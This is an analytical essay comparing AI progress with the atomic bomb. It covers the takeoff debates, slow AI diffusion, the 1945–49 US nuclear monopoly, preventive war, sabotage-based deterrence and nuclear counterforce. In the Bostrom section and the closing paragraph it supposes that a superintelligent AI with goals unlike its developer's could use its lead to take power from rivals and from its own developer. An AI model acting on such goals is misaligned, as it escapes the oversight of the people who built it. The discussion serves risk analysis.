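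Heavy spending on AI guarantees smooth progress only if some of it goes to the approach that ends up mattering, which depends partly on how well the world is run. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano was imagining a world where investors pursue every profitable idea as soon as anyone knows about it. In such a world, he said, companies would have had mRNA vaccine factories ready before Covid-19. To support his point about neglected areas of research, he compared spending on the first atomic pile and bomb with spending on all military research, and the Wright brothers' spending with all investment in transport.

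### Useful AI that never reaches the economy

Even if weaker AI could transform the economy, governments might not let it. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would help very little while approval took most of the time. He argued that a small improvement on an existing digital currency would run into legal obstacles, whereas Bitcoin succeeded because regulators couldn't easily stop it. He therefore expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI powerful enough to ignore regulators killed everyone. In his example, this happened a few years before the authorities would have approved a self-driving car.

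Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment would all benefit from AI, and he doubted that every country would obstruct all of them. This seems largely right. Companies can sell software with little prior approval, and driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities. Yudkowsky himself said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose something relatively unregulated, such as OpenAI's coding model. Regulation probably has more influence on where AI has its early effects than on whether it has any.

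But Yudkowsky's objection does weaken the output test. If laws slow change in medicine, housing and transport, output could miss its four-year doubling even if AI ability had grown smoothly. His own forecast is also hard to check against output, because it matches Christiano's until very late. The two discussed 10% growth in one year as an earlier sign. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own, although his model didn't rule it out.

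### Why general-purpose technologies spread slowly

A general-purpose technology, as economists use the term, has many uses across the economy and keeps improving. Electricity is the standard example. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, which drove the same shafts and belts. The motors already worked, but much of the benefit came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

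In *Engines of Power* (2021), political scientist Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that theories of military innovation concentrate on narrow inventions such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, and neglect more fundamental ones such as electricity and the computer. They conclude that general-purpose technologies have broad, delayed military effects, which come partly through a more productive economy. The atomic bomb is a good example of such an indirect effect. It appeared very suddenly, but enriching uranium for it at Oak Ridge took enormous amounts of electricity, a technology that had been spreading gradually for sixty years.

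In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Narayanan separates the invention of a method from innovation, which turns it into products, and from diffusion, in which people adopt the products and adapt to them. For example, language models are an invention, an AI code editor is a product, people who build simple apps with the editor are early adopters, and extreme personalisation of software would be a later adaptation. Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, since testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. Each stage has its own delays, so the effects of a sudden invention can still be gradual.

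*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the "normal technology" thesis as a very weak claim. The thesis is that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. These have included some of the most disruptive technologies in history, so the thesis is not a forecast that AI will be unremarkable. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first.

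Adoption might speed up because AI could do some of the adapting. An AI agent, which can carry out a series of steps by itself, might rewrite a company's old software, reorganise its records and teach its staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. Christiano made a similar point about delays in his 2018 essay. Existing AI took a long time to put to work and very powerful AI would take little, so he expected systems in between to take an intermediate time, and adoption to accelerate without a sudden break. New companies could also grow up around AI, with no old habits to change.

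Agents would still need permission to act, and somebody would have to answer for their mistakes. A hospital might take months to decide whether to trust an agent that could reorganise its records in an afternoon. The reply is therefore more convincing for tasks inside a software company than for tasks that involve many organisations. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Coding agents probably come closest, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

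### Money, adoption and results by late 2026

AI attracted large investment and revenue early. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it for AI data centres. Revenue has also grown quickly. Annualised revenue scales up recent sales to a full year, and Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

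Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a US Census survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that many more large companies were expanding their use of agents than a year earlier, but the number of companies reporting any effect on their operating profits had not risen.

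| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies | $410 billion in 2025 | $725 billion planned for 2026 | Up 77% in a year |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Over $20 billion in 2025 | Over $40 billion in August 2026 | Roughly doubled |
| Companies with over $1 billion in revenue that are expanding their use of agents | 27% | 40% | Up 13 points in a year |
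| US firms using AI | 18% | 22% | Up 4 points in eight months |
| Companies reporting any effect on operating profit | 37% | 37% | None in a year |

If the Census figure kept rising by four points every eight months, it would reach half of all firms in a little under five years. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, and if the odds of a firm using AI kept growing at their recent rate, it would take about three and a half years. Either would be fast compared with factory electrification. But the survey counts a firm once whether it uses AI for a single task or for most of its work, so it doesn't measure how much AI has changed the average firm.

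A study of programmers suggests where some of the benefit gets lost. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise correspondingly. A simple model can produce the same gap. If writing code takes about 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, releases increase by

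1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) − 1 ≈ 30%

The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it runs, then takes most of the time. The missing downloads are a different problem, since people may not want 30% more software.

These figures support Christiano's claim that large investments in AI would come before the most powerful systems. In 2021 he described a world in which Google spent hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, companies rushed to build more chip factories and AI revenues reached the trillions. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The world of 2026 partly matches Christiano's description. Alphabet alone plans about $200 billion of capital spending, according to SiliconANGLE, though its data centres also serve ordinary customers and AI revenues are still far below a trillion dollars. Christiano had also guessed that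 revenue from OpenAI's coding model would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. OpenAI's total revenue has since grown faster than that.

The rest of his argument can barely be tested against world output yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualised revenue of about $105 billion, less than 0.1% of world output. If that revenue doubled every year and every dollar were new output, it would add about 0.1 percentage points to world growth in the first year and wouldn't add a full point until the fifth. Both men would therefore expect an ordinary growth rate in 2026. Revenue, capital spending and surveys of firms are better early signs than output, although a laboratory could still develop something much more powerful than anything it sells.

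Yudkowsky expected this, because prototypes are usually well ahead of commercial products. Narayanan uses the same gap to explain why AI's effects will take a long time to spread. The two positions are compatible if most of AI's effects need the cooperation of many people and organisations but a few dangerous ones don't.

### One scale for explosives and none for AI

Engineers can compare gunpowder, TNT and an atomic bomb on a single scale of explosive energy, and they can estimate fairly well how much damage a given energy will do. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with a thousand times the energy destroys about a hundred times the area. These measures made it easy for people in 1945 to agree that something extraordinary had happened.

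When Christiano proposed measuring the yearly progress of AI systems, Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested either the computation needed to do a given task, which tends to fall as methods improve, or the quality of results from fixed resources. Yudkowsky agreed the first would be interesting but doubted it would measure anything important.

A similar argument broke out over GPT-3. According to Astral Codex Ten, a commenter, Matthew Barnett, showed that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, an old test of how well a program predicts text. Gwern answered that the score had nothing to do with why GPT-3 mattered, because nobody could have known in advance that a model would be useful at 0.80 bits per character and largely useless at 0.90. Yudkowsky added that a smooth trend is little comfort if nobody knows which point on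 it corresponds to a dangerous ability.

Christiano replied that he was happy to make gradualist predictions about any measure his critics preferred, including the jobs AI does and the money people pay for it. This is a fair challenge, because a claim that AI will leap is hard to test until somebody names the measure. But it doesn't solve the problem of predicting AI's effects from its scores.

A generally useful technology can still bring sudden change to one field. Astral Codex Ten mentions an AI that reinvented the nerve agent VX after six hours of computation. Its developers had built it to look for medicines, so the same ability had both a commercial use and a terrible one. That system was specialised, but general models raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest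 in its safety framework. Only seven months earlier, it had first treated a model as reaching the level below. Most customers use Astra for everyday work such as coding, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The Manhattan Project's leaders knew they were building a weapon, and the work would have stopped without a government willing to pay for one. An AI company can produce a model with dangerous skills while trying to build a better assistant, and its customers cover part of the cost. The company may discover what the model can do only by testing it after training, and it will find only the abilities it thought to test for.

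## The American monopoly and what a lead in AI would give

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Some writers expect AI to bring a similar period, in which one country or company has a far more capable system than anyone else. They argue that if capability jumps, even a short lead could make its holder vastly more powerful than its rivals and give it a decisive strategic advantage.

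In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* (2018), Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been decisive and a two-year lead probably would not. He thought any other technology would need a much longer lead, and he asked readers who knew the history to correct him. One reader replied that four years of progress in tanks, fighter planes or code-breaking would also have decided the Second World War if one side had simply been given it. Another thought a nuclear lead would have to last ten years to be decisive. Others thought the United States did have a decisive advantage and chose not to use it.

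The American lead was almost exactly as long as Christiano thought necessary, yet it didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin or building its own bomb. Perhaps the United States was unable or unwilling to impose its will, or didn't know how little time it had.

### Whether the bombs could have won a war

*The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter on the early postwar military balance, describes an American atomic force that could not have struck quickly. From 1946 to mid-1948 the United States had only about 30 to 35 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and in mid-1948 all the crews together could prepare two a day. The bombers had no fighter escorts and poor information about their targets. When General Curtis LeMay took over the strategic bomber force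 in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target. Half of the simulated bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet from the target, too far away for a bomb like Hiroshima's to destroy it.

The Soviet army had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising. British officials estimated in March 1949 that the Western powers could muster about ten divisions to oppose it. American officials judged in a policy paper of November 1948 that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. Some of these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but American planners took them seriously. They planned to retreat first, then bomb Soviet industry for months while the United States raised an army to retake Europe.

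In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated what the opening attack, atomic strikes on 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days, would achieve if it went as planned. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but they did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. They thought most of its people would become more willing to fight, and its armies could still advance rapidly into Western Europe, though fuel shortages would weaken them later.

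Even this forecast assumed that every bomb reached its target area and that half landed within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. If bombs scatter around the aiming point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the accuracy of LeMay's exercise implies

share within 3,000 feet = 1 − 2^(−(3,000 ÷ 10,100)²) ≈ 6%

LeMay then trained his crews hard, so they would probably have done better by the middle of 1949. But the committee also did not account for the bombers that Soviet defences would have shot down.

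Christiano was therefore probably right that two years would not have been enough. After two years the United States had 13 bombs by the official count and about 30 planes to carry them. Four years also looks too short, at least for forcing a surrender by bombing alone. A longer lead would have been worth much more, because the stockpile was growing fast and longer-range bombers were entering service.

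One commenter on Christiano's post suggested measuring the bomb's value by the time needed to destroy each target, rather than in dollars or tons of TNT, because a single plane could now do the work of a whole bombing campaign. That is a better measure of military power, but the early arsenal was not decisive even by that measure. The crews of 1948 could assemble two bombs a day, so they would have needed 35 days just to assemble one for each of the 70 areas, and they had only about 50 bombs.

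A threat might have achieved more than an attack. Soviet leaders played down the bomb in public but privately feared an American strike if war came. Stalin gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 and restrained the French and Italian Communists. Although he blockaded Berlin in June 1948, he accepted defeat rather than escalate when the Western powers supplied the city by air. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to the American monopoly, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of how the bomb affected Soviet decisions about Berlin. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to avoid a war, including the recent loss of more than 20 million people.

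### Whether anyone knew how long it would last

American officials didn't know their monopoly would last four years, so they could not plan around that length of time. The historian Michael Gordin collects their forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

| Forecaster | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Groves, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
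| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps the end of 1947 |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| The CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The people with the most secret information tended to make the worst forecasts. Groves knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that the ruined Soviet economy could build the necessary plants. Both obstacles slowed the Soviet project, but uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful, and Groves hadn't allowed for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice everything else to the bomb. He also doesn't seem to have allowed for the Soviet spies in his own project. The United States had no agents in the Soviet Union who could correct him.

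A leader whose advantage is growing does best to act just before rivals catch up, so the American government's overestimate of its lead made it reasonable to wait. The stockpile was doubling about every eight months, so two more years would multiply it roughly eightfold. In September 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was nearly five years away, but the monopoly ended 11 months later.

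Gordin thinks forecasting artificial general intelligence is harder than forecasting the Soviet bomb. The Americans had one rival to watch and knew what it was trying to build. Even so, they often failed to specify whether "having the bomb" meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable arsenal. AI forecasters have the same trouble with definitions, and companies keep the most relevant facts secret. An AI developer might not know that it has a decisive lead, or might think it has one when a rival is weeks behind.

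American ignorance about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb is a better explanation for delaying an attack than for deciding against one. The Americans who wanted to attack first expected the Soviets to get the bomb eventually, and they saw the uncertain date as a reason to hurry.

### Why preventive war never became policy

These advocates wanted a preventive war, an attack on the Soviet Union before it could threaten the United States. The best known is the mathematician John von Neumann. American Heritage's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a notice of William Poundstone's book about him, quotes his remark, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" It dates the remark to *Life* magazine in 1950, though writers usually trace it to the magazine's 1957 obituary of him. Both dates fall after the monopoly ended, so the remark is evidence of how von Neumann thought, but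 not of advice that Truman rejected during the monopoly.

Others made the case earlier. In 1947, an official board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini concluded that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence against atomic attack (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). It wanted the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked these passages for Truman's attention and told him that the decision was political. Truman rejected preventive war in his memoirs, writing, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

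In 1950 the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of the Air War College for recommending a preventive war in an interview. Gentile stresses that American planners of the period expected to win a future war with atomic bombs and weren't relying on deterrence. Striking first suited their theory of air power but conflicted with the American ideal of never attacking first.

In *Nuclear Monopoly*, the political scientist George Quester argues that the United States did not use its monopoly to attack mainly because it was unwilling to. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, by Blackwell, summarises his view as being that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Quester lists Churchill, Groves, Szilard and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those who advocated using the monopoly. Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war to avoid a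 later war in which both sides had the bomb. Quester also doubted that an attack would have preserved the monopoly permanently, since the United States would have had to stop every other country from building a bomb for as long as anyone knew how.

The years after 1949 help to separate unwillingness from inability as explanations. By 1954 the United States had far more atomic weapons than the Soviet Union, and long-range bombers to deliver them. American leaders knew that the monopoly was over and that their remaining advantage would shrink, yet President Eisenhower's security policy that year rejected preventive war. This suggests that unwillingness mattered a good deal, though by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated, at least against Europe. For most of the monopoly, inability is a sufficient explanation, because a president who wanted to conquer the Soviet Union in 1947 would have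 lacked the means.

### Bostrom and Aschenbrenner on AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if takeoff lasted only days or weeks, the first project to begin it would probably finish before a second one started. He asks whether such a project would use its advantage to take control, and compares its position loosely to that of the United States from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. He thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one by building up its arsenal. It could then have threatened to destroy any rival nuclear programme. It could also have offered to give up its bombs to a strong international authority. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed something close to this, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

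Bostrom thinks an AI might behave differently. People are reluctant to gamble what they have for total power, they follow moral rules, and their governments are divided and confused about their aims. A superintelligent AI need not have any of these limits. Compared with the American case, this removes unwillingness and perhaps much of the ignorance, but not inability, since an AI with no scruples would still need some way to defeat everyone else.

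In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares human-level AI with the fission bomb and superintelligence with the hydrogen bomb. The Hiroshima bomb did roughly as much damage as a large fleet of bombers had done to Tokyo. The hydrogen bomb came seven years later, was about a thousand times more powerful, and could threaten a whole country. He expects superintelligence to come soon after human-level AI and, like the hydrogen bomb, to be as important a step as the one before it.

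His figures are about right. The first full hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952, yielded about 10 megatons, some 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The area destroyed grows more slowly than the yield, so it increased perhaps eightyfold. But the hydrogen bomb is a poor precedent for a decisive lead, because the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later and could deter an attack in the meantime with its fission bombs.

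Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, even against a country with nuclear weapons. If AI made military research ten times faster, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of progress at the old rate. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the 1991 war can't show whether such an advantage would be decisive against a country that has them.

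### Sabotage as deterrence

Government bodies have used the nuclear comparison mainly to call for a large national effort. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. A year later President Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission, a plan to use AI in scientific research, called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Calling for an effort on that scale does not require showing that AI resembles fission. But the commission also wanted the United States to develop artificial general intelligence first, which matters much more if the first country to do so gains a decisive advantage.

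*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues against such a project because rivals would try to stop it. If one country succeeded, it might dominate the others, and if it lost control of its AI, everyone might suffer. Rivals would have reason to sabotage the project either way. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, then bomb data centres if those failed. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which each side refrains from nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate. It suggests making the situation more stable by agreeing which projects are threatening, building data centres far from cities, and making clear how a conflict would escalate.

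The comparison with mutual assured destruction is loose. A nuclear power can retaliate after it is attacked, but a country that wants to stop a superintelligence has to act before the system is finished. That makes the plan more like the preventive attacks that Truman rejected. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND raised this kind of objection in 2025, and also doubted that governments could reliably tell when a rival was close to a dangerous threshold. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja later replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing mainly that the alternatives are worse.

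The monopoly years partly support the critics. The United States badly wanted to know how close the Soviet Union was to building a bomb, but found out only after the first Soviet test. Data centres are much easier to see than secret Soviet laboratories, and rivals may have spies in AI companies, as the Soviet Union did in the Manhattan Project. But a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show whether its computers are running AI for customers or using AI to develop better AI.

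### The arsenals a lead would have to overcome

During its monopoly the United States faced a rival with no nuclear weapons, whereas a country that led in AI today would face rivals that have them. This may be the most important strategic difference between the two cases. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani argue that AI probably won't let a country overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They point out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet can't force it to do things it strongly opposes.

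To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, disable the systems that command them, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. AI could help with each. It might combine faint signals from many sensors to track submarines, or search satellite images for the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. But one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker can't afford to miss any. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the chance of destroying them all is

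0.99^100 ≈ 37%

For a 95% chance of complete success, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.95% against each launcher. This assumes the chances are independent, which they aren't, since one good decoy might save many launchers and one breakthrough in tracking might expose them all. An attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole operation, because a realistic test might look like the start of a war.

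The defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy launchers and recordings of submarine noise. It can also prepare to retaliate after losing its leaders. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system intended to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed its command. Winter-Levy adds that it is a political question whether destroying 90% of the defender's weapons would be useful. Many academic strategists think the surviving 10% would deter any sane leader, while American policy has long treated reducing the damage from a nuclear war as worthwhile.

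In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) gives more weight to cost. Governments could already build vast networks of radar satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors if these weren't so expensive. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a lead in AI might then build defences faster than a rival could build missiles to defeat them. He gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. If the interceptor's cost fell to $100,000, defence would become cheaper than attack.

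But that example needs a hundredfold reduction, because a tenfold one would only bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. Even a tenfold reduction is hard to get from Pimpale's figures for two American rocket companies. Research and administration, which he considers mostly intellectual work, account for 49% to 69% of their spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale expects some savings in production, since engineers and inspectors do part of the work and components often cost far more than their materials. He also expects larger savings on military equipment than on commercial rockets. The change he predicts seems plausible, but its size is uncertain, and a rival a few months behind in AI would be cutting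 its own costs too.

Pimpale estimates that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so an attack on a rival's nuclear forces might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. The prospect of killing civilians on a huge scale weakened American leaders' will to attack in the 1940s. If AI made a disarming attack both feasible and much less deadly, it would weaken two of the three explanations for restraint.

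### A lead of months that can grow

According to Winter-Levy, the outcome depends on whether AI gives one side a military advantage faster than the other can adapt. Thousands of new satellites and interceptors would take years to build and everyone would see them, but a sudden improvement in software that reads existing satellite images might give no outward sign. A fast takeoff could therefore leave one country's forces briefly vulnerable without its government knowing. Even then, the leading country's generals would need to test the system and change their plans, and its president would have to risk millions of lives on the system having found every submarine.

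AI leads have recently lasted months, not years, but a lead of the same length can be worth more when progress speeds up. Suppose two developers follow the same path four months apart and ability, on some scale, doubles every four months. The leader is always twice as capable. If ability starts to double every month, the same four months make the leader

2^4 = 16

times as capable. If the leader's AI also speeds up its own research, and the follower can't use that AI, the gap in time may grow too. The American atomic lead had no such feedback, since an extra bomb did nothing to help Oak Ridge enrich more uranium.

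The lead shrinks again if progress levels off, because the follower is still only a few months behind. Before then, a developer would have to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting one. It might do this by persuading others to accept its terms, disabling their AI projects or building weapons they couldn't match. Since AI developers don't have to wait for fissile material, the four-year figure from the nuclear case is no guide to how long an AI lead would have to last.

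The owner of the most capable AI may not benefit from the lead, though. Atomic bombs had no goals of their own, and Truman could keep the arsenal in civilian hands. If a developer trained a superintelligent AI whose goals differed from the developer's, whatever increased the AI's advantage over rivals would also increase its advantage over the developer. Partly because of this risk, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead comfortable enough to allow some extra months for safety work. This would help only if the developer were willing to give up part of its lead, and it would have to decide without knowing how close its rivals were.
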